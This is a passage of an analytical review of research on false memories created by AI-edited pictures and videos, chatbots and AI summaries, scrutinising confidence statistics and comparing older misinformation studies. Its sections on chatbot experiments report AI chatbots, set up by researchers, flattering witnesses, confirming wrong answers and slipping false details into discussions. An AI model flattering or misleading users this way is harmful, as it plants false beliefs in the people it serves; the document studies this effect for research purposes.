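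The clues may also have innocent explanations. A person with one error contributes a single rating, and single ratings vary more than averages of four or five, so the spread would be wider in the low-error groups even without zeros. Perhaps some control participants made one mistake each and gave it a 1 or a 2. The clues make it reasonable to ask the researchers how they calculated the averages, but they can't establish the answer.

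Zeros would hardly affect the 0.39-point difference between the edited-image and edited-video groups, because few people in either group can have had no errors. The difference would still be some evidence that videos of edited pictures leave people surer of their errors than edited stills do, although it is the weakest of the three significant differences.

The estimated loss of resolution would also be smaller. With seven zeros, the control group's true confidence would be 5.29 in wrong answers and, by the same calculation as before, about 5.55 in right ones, a gap of only a quarter of a point. The estimated average confidence in the edited-video group's extra errors would fall from 6.2 to about 5.5, the same as for the right answers they replaced.

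### Confidence that did not fall

A simpler comparison counts only the "agree" and "disagree" answers, leaving out "unsure". In the control group, 78% of these were right, compared with 53% in the edited-video group. The zeros, if there were any, make little difference to this comparison.

Average confidence across all answers, right and wrong, can be estimated from the same published figures at about 5.2 in the control group (5.5 if seven people were entered as zero) and about 5.4 in the edited-video group. Confidence was roughly the same in both groups, although accuracy was 25 percentage points lower in the edited-video group.

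The claim that people's confidence did not fall with their accuracy is more modest than the claim that AI videos inflate confidence in false memories, and the evidence for it is better. It relies mainly on the large fall in accuracy, about which there is little statistical doubt, and on confidence ratings that show no sign of a matching fall. People also did not choose "unsure" more often, even though almost half of their definite answers were now wrong.

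## Other experiments with chatbots, AI summaries and fake videos

Several research teams have used AI to give people false details and then tested their memory. The details led to errors whether they came from a chatbot, a written summary or a fake film clip. Fewer of these experiments measured confidence, and none firmly supports the finding that AI videos make people surer of their false memories.

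### Misleading chatbots

In August 2024, a month before the picture experiment was posted, four of its five authors and two other colleagues posted another one. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop. Participants couldn't pause the video. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four conditions.

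The control group went straight to the memory test. A second group first filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained something false. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The fourth group talked to a generative chatbot, built on a large language model, which asked the same questions and replied to the answers. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

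The researchers had instructed the generative chatbot to agree with each answer and reinforce it. When someone wrongly answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces, and praised their attention to detail. The experiment therefore shows the effect a flattering interviewer who asks leading questions can have. A chatbot without those instructions might have less effect.

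Five questions in the memory test were about the false details. The control group had false memories on 10.8% of them, the survey group on 21.6%, the scripted-chatbot group on 26.8% and the generative-chatbot group on 36.4%, more than three times the control group's rate. The 36.4% is a share of answers, equal to an average of 1.82 false memories out of five per person, though Chan and colleagues in places describe it as a share of users.

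The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey (p = 0.59), so the chat window by itself made little difference. The generative chatbot produced significantly more than either, most likely because of its replies, since the questions were the same.

A week later, participants answered the memory questions again. The generative-chatbot group averaged 1.84 false memories, almost exactly as many as before, but the control group's average had nearly doubled, from 0.54 to 1.02. The chatbot's effect lasted, but the ratio between the two groups fell from 3.4 to 1.8 because people who had never been exposed to the false details made more of the same errors.

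The same laboratory then tested a less obvious kind of deception, a chatbot that mixed false details into a discussion of an article. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which had 180 participants. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the procedure. Each participant read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, and then did a short filler task. The researchers then divided the participants into five groups of 36. One group did nothing further, two read an AI-written summary of the article, and two discussed the article with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In each pair, one group got only correct information and the other got a mix of true and false points.

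Participants then answered 15 questions about whether each point had appeared in the original article. Five of the questions were about the false details. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. According to an unsigned blog post about the experiment, their rate of false memories was 2.92 times the control group's, but this figure is not in the paper's abstract.

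The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. According to the abstract, it increased false memories, but Hedrih writes that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Both can be true if the average rose by an amount that wasn't statistically significant. With 36 people in a group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In both experiments, a chatbot that could respond distorted people's memories more than a fixed text did, but neither experiment shows why. A chatbot can repeat a false detail, build on it and connect it to something the person has just said. People may also pay more attention to a conversation than to a page. The researchers would have to give the summary readers the same false details as the chatbot users, the same number of times, to separate these explanations.

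### A misleading summary one or two days later

Participants in both chatbot experiments encountered the false information soon after the event. In the experiment from Georgetown University and the University of Washington, participants encountered it a day or two later, which is closer to when someone might read a report of an incident they had witnessed.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, first checked how often real AI summaries contain mistakes. They asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to summarize each of two 25-second animated clips five times. In both clips, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the prompt asked for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words, without speculation. Each of the 20 summaries contained 7 to 21 mistakes,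 and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

For the memory experiment, the researchers recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, another online service that supplies participants. Each person watched one of the two clips, which differed only in whether the car approached a stop sign or a yield sign. After 24 to 48 hours, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original video.

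Accounts of the study give two sample sizes, 331 and 328. The Russian report *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Medical Insider, 2026) explains the difference. Of the 360 participants in the first session, 331 also completed the second. The researchers then excluded three who had failed attention checks, so the main results are based on 328 people.

Of those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. Participants otherwise remembered the video well. They answered an average of 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly, and 96.6% remembered that the scene took place in daylight, which the summary hadn't mentioned.

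With two possible answers, people who had forgotten the sign would guess right about half the time. The score of 44.8% is slightly lower than that, even though some participants must still have remembered the sign. Many of the others must therefore have taken their answer from the summary.

The gap of 39 percentage points overstates the harm, however, because the accurate summary reminded people of the correct sign. The experiment should have included a third group whose summary left the sign out. If that group had scored 70%, for example, the misleading summary would have lowered scores by 25 points and the accurate one would have raised them by 14. The picture experiment has a similar weakness, because its control group saw the correct details twice.

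The timing probably also favored a large effect. SmarterArticles compares the experiment with a 1978 series of experiments by Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, in which 1,242 people saw slides of a car accident and some later received false information about a stop or yield sign. The false information impaired memory more when people received it just before the test than immediately after the slides. Sim and colleagues also placed the summary just before the test.

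The researchers edited the wrong sign into a summary that ChatGPT had written. In the first part of the study, about two-thirds of the AI summaries misstated something central, but the most common error was leaving things out. SmarterArticles is therefore only partly right to argue that the edit matters less than it seems because such errors are routine. The experiment did not test whether a summary that omits the collision weakens a reader's memory of it, or whether the reader notices that something is missing.

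### Whether it matters that the source is AI

Sim and colleagues told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among people who read the misleading version, 46.3% of those told it was by AI and 43.4% of those told it was by a transcriber chose the right sign, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' trust in AI and how often they used chatbots made no significant difference either.

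Neuroscience News overstated the result when it concluded that knowing about the AI gave no protection. With roughly 80 people in each group, the true benefit of the label could plausibly have been as high as 18 percentage points, or the label could have done some harm. The label also named only the writer and did not warn that the summary might contain errors, so the experiment did not test the effect of warnings.

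Other comparisons also suggest that the false detail matters more than the technology that delivers it. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a social robot gave people incorrect information before a recognition test and influenced them about as much as a human did.

In 2023, Gillian Murphy and colleagues at University College Cork showed 436 people deepfake clips or written descriptions of film remakes that do not exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. On average, 49% of participants reported remembering a fake remake, and the clips were no more effective than the text at producing these false memories. The researchers mainly reported how many people claimed to remember the films, rather than how confident they were.

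The deepfakes of 2023 were cruder than today's, and a film that someone might have heard of years ago is easier to misremember than a photograph seen minutes earlier. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that video is necessarily more persuasive than text. Older research provides another. Chan and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Alan Scoboria and colleagues of eight studies in which researchers had tried to plant a memory of an invented event. Of the 423 participants, 30.4% formed a false memory. The rate rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included personal information and an imagination exercise but no photograph of the event. People may imagine a scene more freely when no picture fixes the details, though that figure doesn't separate the effect of leaving out the photograph from the effects of the other two conditions.

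The picture experiment can't show whether edited pictures mislead people more than written descriptions of the same edits, because none of its groups read such descriptions. If a sentence saying there had been a stop sign in the street misled people as much as an edited picture did, the danger would come more from false details in any form than from image generators in particular.

Fake videos of oneself could have a different effect, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. A 2026 report about the Sora app described a user who was troubled by videos of himself. A single case can't show how often such videos change what people remember, and a person can find a fake video disturbing without believing that the events in it happened.

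### Confidence in the witness interviews

The witness-interview experiment appears to support the claim about confidence. Chan and colleagues report that average confidence in false memories was about twice as high in the generative-chatbot group as in the control group (1.02 versus 0.48, p < 0.001). The survey and scripted-chatbot groups were also significantly more confident in their false memories than the control group. Confidence in true memories (about 2.2) did not differ significantly between the four groups. The questions about confidence were exploratory; the researchers' three preregistered hypotheses concerned only the number of false memories.

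The picture experiment had the same pattern, with a much smaller rise. But the published confidence averages for the witness interviews almost certainly include people who had no false memories.

The control group averaged 0.54 false memories per person, or 27 among 50 people, so at least 23 people had none. Leaving them out of the comparison would have made the control group less than half as large as the generative-chatbot group, but the published statistics suggest groups of similar size. The calculation used for the picture experiment gives an overall test statistic of about 17.4 if everyone was included and about 16 if people without false memories were left out. Chan and colleagues report 17.2. Nearly everyone therefore seems to have received a confidence value, which was probably zero for people without false memories.

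The last two columns of the table estimate how much those zeros would matter. The first is the share of people without false memories, estimated from each group's published average and standard deviation. The second is the average confidence of people with false memories, assuming that those without were entered as zero.

| Group | False memories (out of 5) | Published confidence | Estimated share with none | Estimated confidence of the rest |
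|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 0.48 | 64% | 1.3 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 0.84 | 26% | 1.1 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 0.81 | 33% | 1.2 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.02 | 15% | 1.2 |

On these estimates, the chatbot gave many more people false memories but did not make people more confident in them. The few people in the control group who had false memories were about as confident in them as everyone else who had them.

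The results after a week fit this explanation. The control group's confidence in its true memories fell slightly, from 2.28 to 2.17, as one would expect, but its published confidence in false memories rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.68. The number of false memories nearly doubled over the same week, so fewer people would have been entered as zero, and that alone would raise the average. It would be odd for people to become surer of their false memories while becoming less sure of their true ones.

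Chan and colleagues also report that after one week, the generative-chatbot group was still more confident in its false memories than the control group, at 1.12 against 0.68 (p = 0.004). The same estimate narrows the gap to about 1.3 against 1.2. A small real difference may remain, because the generative-chatbot group was also more confident than the scripted-chatbot group (p = 0.03), and those two groups differed less in how many people had no false memories.

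This makes the picture experiment's confidence result look weaker, because zeros could explain most of the rise there too. If the teams entered zeros in one dataset, they probably did so in the other, since they share four members and ran the same kind of rank tests on the same kind of averages within weeks of each other.

The two experiments would still differ in how well confidence tracked accuracy. By the estimates in the table, people in the witness experiment rated their confidence at about 1.2 for false memories and 2.2 for true ones, whichever group they were in. Their confidence was still a useful guide to accuracy, so a detective who discounted hesitant answers would have discarded many of the errors. The people who saw edited videos were about as sure of wrong answers as of right ones. Part of this difference may come from the questions, since details that nobody had seen in the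 robbery video may have been easier to doubt than a changed detail in a photograph.

### Experiments in which confidence fell

In the experiment with articles, by contrast, Hedrih reports that people who had discussed an article with the misleading chatbot were less confident in their correct memories than those who had received honest information, and had the lowest overall confidence in their memories. In Flam's column, Pataranutaporn said that misleading summaries had also made people less confident in the true information they recalled.

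Neither Hedrih nor Flam separately reports confidence in false memories, which is needed for a comparison with the picture experiment. The overall average can't replace that result, because if people are less sure of false memories than of true ones, a group with more false memories will have lower average confidence even if confidence in each kind of memory stays the same. The drop in confidence for correct memories is more informative, because adding false memories to the average can't cause it.

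Lower confidence in correct memories can also do harm. If people become less sure of their correct memories but no less sure of their errors, their confidence distinguishes less well between the two (lower resolution), and a listener who ignores hesitant answers will miss more correct ones.

Edited videos did not lower confidence in right answers as the misleading chatbot did, possibly because the chatbot mixed false points with true ones about the same article. People who noticed one contradiction may have begun to doubt everything they had read, while people who saw edited pictures had little reason to doubt the unedited ones. This is a guess, and the researchers would need to ask participants what they had noticed to test it.

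Confidence also fell in an experiment that gave participants no false information. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and elaborated on them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and texts came from working with AI. This tested source monitoring, the process of judging where a remembered detail came from.

People identified an idea's source correctly 92.4% of the time when they had done everything themselves and 79.3% of the time when they had used AI for both steps. Accuracy was far lower when they had used AI for only one step: 64.0% if the idea was their own but AI had helped to elaborate it, and 37.7% if the idea had come from AI but they had elaborated it alone. They still recognized about 97% of ideas that had come from AI. When they had elaborated one of these alone, in most cases they remembered it but wrongly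 thought it was theirs.

People's average confidence about where an idea came from was 85.2 out of 100 when they had worked without AI, and only about five or six points lower when they had used AI at either stage. Accuracy fell by up to 55 points. If the ratings are read as percentages, people who had worked alone were slightly underconfident, while people who had developed an AI's idea by themselves were about 80% sure of answers that were right 38% of the time.

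This is the clearest case outside the picture experiment of confidence not matching accuracy. It doesn't show confidence rising, and participants had to judge where an idea had come from rather than what a scene had looked like. But participants in the picture experiment also had to judge where a remembered detail came from when they decided whether a stop sign belonged to the first picture or the second.

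### Confidence in judging videos

*Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) concerns how well people detect deepfakes with both picture and sound when they see them repeatedly. Confidence here refers to participants' judgments of whether a clip is real, rather than to their memories of an event. Participants did better when they judged the clips again after receiving feedback on each one. However, some errors persisted, participants changed some correct judgments to wrong ones, and their confidence was often higher or lower than their accuracy justified. The researchers conclude that remembering an earlier viewing, or the feedback on it, is not a reliable way to check whether a video is real.

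That conclusion concerns memory as well as detection, because someone who learns that a clip is fake must later remember both the clip and the correction. But confidence that a video is genuine is different from confidence in a memory of an event, and one can be high while the other is low.

The MIT Media Lab's project *Seeing Is Not Believing* is about people's loss of confidence in authentic videos. A witness who distrusts every video might resist a fake one, but might also reject genuine footage that could correct a mistaken memory. Because the project is about trust in videos, it can neither confirm nor contradict a finding about people's confidence in their memories.

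### Where the experiments agree

The evidence on memory errors is consistent and no longer comes from just one laboratory. The film experiment came from Ireland and the summary experiment from Georgetown and Washington, and both found that many people misremember after receiving false information. The witness and article experiments used different materials but came from the team behind the picture experiment, so they are less independent evidence.

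None of the experiments replicates the finding that AI-generated videos make people more confident in false memories. The witness interviews come closest because they reported a rise in confidence, but that rise probably reflects the number of people with false memories. The article experiment found lower confidence in correct memories. For the summary experiment, neither the abstract nor the detailed accounts by SmarterArticles and Medical Insider mention a confidence result. None of these experiments used altered versions of pictures that people had just seen, so they don't show whether videos have an effect that chatbots and text do not.

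There is better support for the more modest claim that people can lose a lot of accuracy without losing much confidence. That support comes from the picture experiment and *The AI Memory Gap*, which measured different kinds of memory. In the article experiment, however, confidence fell along with accuracy, though the published accounts don't give the size of the drop in confidence.

| Study | Medium | Time from event to test | Effect on errors | Effect on confidence |
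|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | Deepfake film clips or text | Not applicable (invented films) | 49% remembered a fake remake; clips no worse than text | No main result |
| Chan and colleagues | Survey or chatbot interview | Same session and one week | Generative chatbot 3.4 times control, then 1.8 times | Reported as double in false memories, probably because of zeros |
| *Slip Through the Chat* | AI summary or chatbot | Same session | Most false memories after misleading chatbot | Lower in correct memories; false memories not given separately |
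| Sim and colleagues | AI-written summary | 24 to 48 hours | 44.8% correct after misleading summary, 83.6% after accurate one | None reported |
| *The AI Memory Gap* | Working with a chatbot | One week | Correct source of idea fell from 92.4% to as low as 37.7% | Fell by about 5 or 6 points out of 100 |

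## Why a false memory can feel certain

People can't check a memory against the event itself, so they judge how sure they are by qualities of the memory, such as how vivid it is, how quickly it comes to mind or how strong it feels. Something they see or read afterwards can give a false detail the same qualities, making it feel as certain as a true one. Psychologists disagree about which quality matters most, and most of their evidence is decades older than AI image editors.

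### Quick, confident errors in 1989

Loftus, Donders and colleagues (1989), in *Creating new memories that are quickly accessed and confidently held*, found that after people had merely read a false description, their confidence no longer indicated whether their answers were right. In the first experiment, 204 students watched slides of a man who comes to an office to repair a chair and steals $20 and a calculator. Four of the slides each showed an object that came in three versions. The man's tool, for example, was a hammer, a screwdriver or a wrench, depending on the student.

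Ten minutes later, the students read an account of the theft, supposedly by a professor who had watched the slides carefully. The account named the wrong version of two objects and used neutral words, such as "tool", for the other two. After another ten minutes, the students answered questions about the slides on a computer that timed their answers, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Fifty-one of these students had to choose between the object they had seen and the one in the false account. They got 68% of the neutral items right but 32% of the misled ones. On neutral items, they were faster and more confident when they were right. On misled items, they chose the wrong object faster than the right one and were equally confident in both choices.

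The change in confidence narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06) but was significant in a second, larger experiment (p < 0.001), in which 162 students read three misleading accounts instead of one before taking the same kind of test. They scored 74% on neutral items and 43% on items they had been misled about.

Misled students gave their wrong answers quickly. Loftus and colleagues concluded that few of them had remembered both the hammer and the screwdriver and weighed one against the other, because that should have taken longer. Some students may have done this, though, and gone unnoticed among faster ones.

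The edited-video group at MIT also seemed equally sure of right and wrong answers. The 1989 result is better evidence that misleading information causes this, because it compares answers from the same students. Their confidence ratings helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones for objects that the account had left alone, but not for objects that it had changed.

### Mistaking where a detail came from

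Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out a framework in *Source Monitoring* for how people judge where their memories come from. Wade and Laney (2008) explain in *Time to rewrite your autobiography?* that people have to infer the source of a memory because they don't know it directly. Memories of real events tend to be more coherent than memories of imagined ones and to contain more sensory details, such as colors and sounds. People therefore tend to treat a vivid, coherent image as a memory of a real event, and they are usually right.

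Suppose a participant in the MIT study sees the masked photograph of a street, and a stop sign comes to mind. The participant did see a stop sign a few minutes earlier, but in the edited picture. The memory is vivid because it is a real memory of the wrong picture. If the participant takes the vividness as evidence that the sign was in the original, they will answer wrongly and feel sure of it.

Nash, Wade and Brewer, in *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*, tested which features of a fake video lead to such mistakes. They filmed 60 students and staff at the University of Warwick as each watched a research assistant perform 26 simple actions and copied them. Two days later, participants watched 12 short clips. Two showed actions, such as saluting, that had not been part of the first session.

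The researchers made three versions of these clips. One group saw a faked split-screen clip in which they appeared to watch the assistant perform the extra actions. Another saw only the assistant's half of the screen, and the third saw a stranger perform the actions in a different room. Participants then rated, from 1 to 8, how strongly they believed they had performed each action and how clearly they remembered doing it.

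All three versions raised both ratings above those for extra actions that had not appeared in any clip. A video of a stranger saluting is no evidence that the viewer ever saluted, so familiarity with the action must have had some effect by itself. But the clips in which participants saw themselves raised the ratings far more than the other two versions did, by over a standard deviation. Nash and colleagues attributed this to credibility, arguing that when people have convincing evidence that something happened, they accept a fainter or less familiar image as a memory of it.

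Showing the right assistant in the right room had no detectable advantage over showing the stranger, but with 20 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Participants sometimes retained the original information. When the researchers told them that they had never performed two of the actions in the video and asked which two, 60% identified both. Some said they worked this out by eliminating the actions they remembered better. A person can therefore rate a false memory highly and still have enough information to reject it when asked which memories are false.

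Credibility may also have played a part in the MIT study, despite the "AI-enhanced" label. The researchers told participants that the second set was a "filtered" version of the first. People usually expect a filter to change a photograph's color or lighting, not to add a military vehicle, so participants could reasonably have treated the filtered picture as good evidence of what the original contained.

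### Answers that come easily

People may also judge an answer by how easily it comes to mind. Psychologists call this ease retrieval fluency. It is often a good guide, because people usually recall things they know well faster than things they don't. But an answer can also come quickly because the person has just come across it somewhere else.

In 1993, Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay used general-knowledge questions to test whether people feel more confident in answers that come to mind easily. Participants first read a list of words that included some correct answers and some plausible wrong ones. For a question about Buffalo Bill's surname, which was Cody, the wrong answer was "Hickok". Participants gave an answer more often, faster and more confidently if they had read it on the list, whether it was right or wrong. They had apparently mistaken the ease of recalling a word they had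 just read for knowledge of the answer.

Ease can affect personal memories too. Nash and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Bernstein, Bruce Whittlesea and Loftus, in which people rated how confident they were that various events had happened to them as children. Some descriptions contained a scrambled word, as in "broke a dwniwo playing ball". People were more confident that an event had happened when they had to unscramble a word to read about it. The researchers suggested that people had mistaken the satisfaction of solving the anagram for a feeling of remembering.

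A participant in the MIT study who looks at the masked street may think of the stop sign first, because the edited picture is more recent. On the fluency account, the sign coming to mind at once is enough to make the answer feel right, even if the participant doesn't picture the sign vividly or think about where it came from.

The fast, confident errors in the 1989 experiments fit this account, but another result from those experiments does not. Most of the students in the first experiment, and about half in the second, took a modified test that did not offer the object from the false account as a choice. For example, a student who had seen a hammer and read about a screwdriver had to choose between a hammer and a wrench. On this test, students were significantly slower on misled items than on neutral ones, but no less confident. If people based their confidence only on speed, the delay should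 have made them less sure. The delay may have been too short to change a rating on a five-point scale, or the students may have known that the test itself had caused it.

### Repetition and confirmation

Both repetition and agreement from other people can raise confidence without making a memory more accurate. In 1996, Maria Zaragoza and Karen Mitchell showed people a video of a burglary and then asked questions that contained false suggestions. When the questions mentioned a false detail three times instead of once, people were more confident that they had seen it in the video and more often said they could consciously recollect it.

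The two experiments by Loftus and colleagues also suggest that repetition can increase confidence in a false memory. In the first, students who read one misleading account were not significantly more confident on misled items than on neutral ones. In the second, students who read three were significantly more confident on the misled items (p < 0.001). But the second experiment also had more participants and a shorter slide show, so repetition may not be the whole reason.

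In 2001, Zaragoza and colleagues studied confirming feedback. They pressed people to answer questions about things that had not happened in a film, which forced them to invent answers. The interviewer told them that some of these answers were correct and responded neutrally to others. A week later, people were more likely to remember the confirmed answers as part of the film than the others, and were more confident about them.

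Fluency readily explains the effect of repetition, because a detail someone has encountered three times comes to mind more easily. Repetition also gives the person more sensory detail to mistake for a memory of the event. Feedback such as "that's right" gives the person a reason to believe the answer, as a convincing fake video does, but no new detail about the film.

The generative chatbot in the witness interviews gave this kind of feedback when it praised people for wrong answers. The picture experiment had no feedback or planned repetition, so neither can explain its results.

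### Confidence as the strength of a memory

According to the memory-strength account, people base their confidence on the strength of a memory trace, which is whatever an experience leaves behind in memory. A trace can be strong because the person looked carefully, for a long time or recently, but its strength does not show which picture it came from.

In a hypothetical example, AI edits a daylight photograph of a street to show dusk. Each participant sees the original once and may then see the edited version. At the test, each has a memory trace of daylight and possibly a competing trace of dusk. They answer according to the stronger trace, and their confidence equals its strength.

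| What the participant saw | Strength of daylight trace | Strength of dusk trace | Answer about the original | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, studied carefully, then edited video | 6 | 5 | Right | 6 |
| Original, at a glance, then edited video | 3 | 5 | Wrong | 5 |
| Original, at a glance, then edited still | 3 | 4 | Wrong | 4 |
| Original, at a glance, and nothing afterwards | 3 | 0 | Right | 3 |

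The participant who studied the original is right and very sure. The three who only glanced at it have equally weak memories of daylight. Two of them then saw an edited version and are wrong but more confident than the third, so a listener would do better to trust the least confident of the three.

This example assumes that the losing trace has no effect on confidence. People might instead base their confidence on how much stronger the winning trace is. The participant who saw the edited video after a glance would then have a confidence of only 2, and conflicting pictures would generally make people hesitant. The evidence favors the example's simpler assumption. In the 1989 study, misled students were at least as confident as the others, and participants in the MIT study did not choose "unsure" more often after seeing two versions of a picture.

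The strength account also explains why confidence is often a good guide to accuracy. If nothing has misled people, strong traces come from the event and weak ones leave them guessing, so confident answers are more often right. This relationship disappears, or even reverses, when something other than the event has left strong traces.

In 2014, Henry Roediger and Andrew DeSoto found both positive and negative correlations between confidence and accuracy with a single procedure. Their participants studied lists of words from categories such as birds, but the researchers had left out the five words people most often name for each category. Participants then judged whether each test word had been on the lists and rated their confidence.

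People were generally more accurate about words they had studied when they were more confident. For related words that were not on the list, higher confidence went with lower accuracy in some analyses, and the procedure could also produce a correlation of about zero. For example, someone who has read "sparrow", "finch" and "wren" may be very sure they also read "robin".

Roediger and DeSoto attributed the reversals to the similarity between the missing words and the studied ones. An edited photograph resembles its original far more than "robin" resembles "wren", so it should be especially likely to produce confident errors. The MIT averages suggest a relationship of about zero between confidence and accuracy in the edited-video group, as with the misled items in 1989, but not a reversal.

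### Doctored photographs and videos before AI

Researchers were planting memories with doctored photographs more than 20 years before the MIT experiment. In *A picture is worth a thousand lies*, Wade, Garry and colleagues (2002) took childhood pictures of 20 people who had never been in a hot-air balloon and pasted them into a photograph of one. In three interviews over one to two weeks, each person tried to remember the balloon ride and three real events from other photographs. The MIT team cites the experiment as having produced false memories in half of its participants.

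At first, nobody remembered the ride. By the end of the first interview, after the interviewer had asked participants to close their eyes and picture the scene, seven reported some memory of it. By the third interview, ten did, four clearly and six partially. On average, less than 30% of what they said about the ride came from the photograph. They supplied the other details themselves, such as a $10 fare or a mother on the ground taking the picture.

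People who recalled the balloon ride were on average 44.5% confident that it had happened, compared with 90.8% for the real events they recalled. Even those with clear false memories were only 66.7% confident. Confidence still helped distinguish false memories from real ones here, possibly because a childhood balloon ride is a much bigger thing to have forgotten than a stop sign.

A genuine photograph can also help create a false memory. Wade and Laney describe an experiment by Lindsay and colleagues in which adults tried to remember putting Slime, a gooey toy, in a teacher's desk. Of the people who only heard a description of this invented event, 23% formed a false memory, compared with 65% of those who also received a real class photograph from the year it supposedly happened. The photograph gave people real faces to use in an imagined scene.

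In 2005, Maryanne Garry and Kimberley Wade found that a description of about 45 words produced more false memory reports than a fake balloon photograph. They suggested that words leave people free to imagine their own details, and that this makes the imagined event come to mind more easily.

A later experiment supports this only in part. In *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, Wade, Garry and colleagues gave 53 people both a description and a photograph of the balloon ride, a few days apart and in different orders. By the final interview, those who had read the description first were more likely to report false images or memories (p = 0.04). But in the first interview, when each person had seen only one of the two, descriptions did not produce more false reports than photographs, although they had in 2005.

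Nash, Wade and Lindsay studied the effect of doctored videos on false memories in *Digitally manipulating memory* (2009), fifteen years before the MIT preprint. Pataranutaporn and colleagues were therefore mistaken when they wrote in the preprint that they believed theirs was the first study of how manipulated videos affect the formation of false memories. In the 2009 study, participants observed and copied simple actions, then watched doctored videos suggesting that they had performed others. They also imagined performing some actions. Two weeks later, either the video or the imagining was often enough by itself to make them believe in or remember things they had not done. The two together had at least as much effect as the sum of their separate effects.

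Two of these researchers, Nash and Wade, had already used doctored video to get false confessions. In experiments that Wade and Laney describe, Nash and Wade filmed people playing a computerized gambling game, then altered the recording so that each player appeared to take money after a wrong answer. Almost everyone who watched the altered video confessed, and over 70% of participants told someone they believed was uninvolved that they had made the mistake.

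In *Innocent but Proven Guilty* (2008), Nash and Wade give a reason to think this might fail. People often take not remembering something as proof that it didn't happen, especially if it would have been recent, and the players had finished the game only two hours earlier.

In another Warwick experiment, the doctored video appeared to show someone else cheating. According to Medical Xpress' *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts* (2009), nearly 40% of people who watched it signed a statement that they had seen the cheating themselves, and another 10% signed when asked again. About 5% of people who had only heard about the cheating signed. Signing doesn't prove that someone remembers seeing the cheating, but these experiments are strong evidence that manipulated video can distort what people report.

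The MIT researchers' claim also conflicts with their introduction, which cites earlier work on deepfakes and false memories. They may still have been the first to test AI-generated videos made from altered versions of pictures that people had just seen. The older videos took hours of manual work or clever filming, and they showed people's own actions or an event they had attended.

### Which account fits the MIT results

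People who watched videos of unedited pictures were no more confident in their errors than the control group, so motion alone doesn't make people surer of their errors. This result doesn't show which of the three accounts is right, though, because the researchers did not deliberately add to those videos any false detail that could seem vivid, come easily to mind or leave a strong trace.

If edited videos increase confidence more than edited stills, source monitoring is a natural explanation. A video of a moving military vehicle has more sensory detail than a still image of one, so a memory of it may seem more like a memory of something real.

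But the original pictures were all stills, so anyone who remembered a vehicle rolling down the street should have been able to work out that the memory came from the second set. Participants may not have thought to check, or they may have remembered the vehicle but not its motion.

On the strength account, videos might leave stronger traces because people look at them for longer. Each video lasted five seconds, but someone could swipe past a still image in one second. The researchers do not report how long people spent on the second set, so longer viewing could explain an effect that seems to come from motion.

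People who watched videos of the unedited pictures had the same estimated confidence in their right answers as the control group, and they gave slightly fewer right answers. If videos leave stronger memory traces, seeing the correct details in motion as well as in a still should have made these people more confident. The result counts against the idea that any AI video strengthens memory for what it shows, unless the generator blurred or altered some of the details.

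The control group was no surer of its right answers than the groups that saw edited pictures. This seems to be another problem for the strength account, because the control group saw each correct detail twice, while the others saw it once and then saw an edited version. But the edited pictures probably displaced mostly weak memories, leaving those groups with fewer right answers, based on their strongest memories. This could have canceled out the advantage of a second look.

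The fluency account is the hardest to assess because the researchers report no response times. If the edited-video group gave wrong answers faster than right ones, as the misled students did in 1989, that would support the account but not prove it, since a strong memory trace could also make an answer both fast and confident.

All three accounts can explain the better-supported result, that people's confidence did not fall along with their accuracy. People had a recent, clear and easily recalled detail to rely on, and nothing about it felt wrong. The accounts differ more over why a video would make people more confident than a still image. That gap in confidence may be partly due to chance, so it is too early to use it to choose among the accounts.

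### Confidence without a changed memory

The MIT results don't show that the edited pictures changed anyone's memory of the originals. Loftus and colleagues list several other reasons why students who saw a hammer in slides might choose a screwdriver after a professor's account mentioned one. Some never noticed the hammer and remember only the account. Some remember both tools but trust the professor more than themselves. Others remember the screwdriver from the account and think they saw it in the slides. Loftus and Hoffman (1989), in *Misinformation and Memory*, argue that people can arrive at the same wrong report in different ways, and that how common each way is depends on how they learned, stored and retrieved the information.

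The modified test, which Michael McCloskey and Zaragoza had introduced in 1985, checks for damage to the original memory. If reading about a screwdriver had erased the memory of the hammer, misled students should have been worse at choosing the hammer over a wrench. But students did no worse on misled items than on neutral ones, getting 68% and 64% right in the first experiment, and 64% and 63% in the second.

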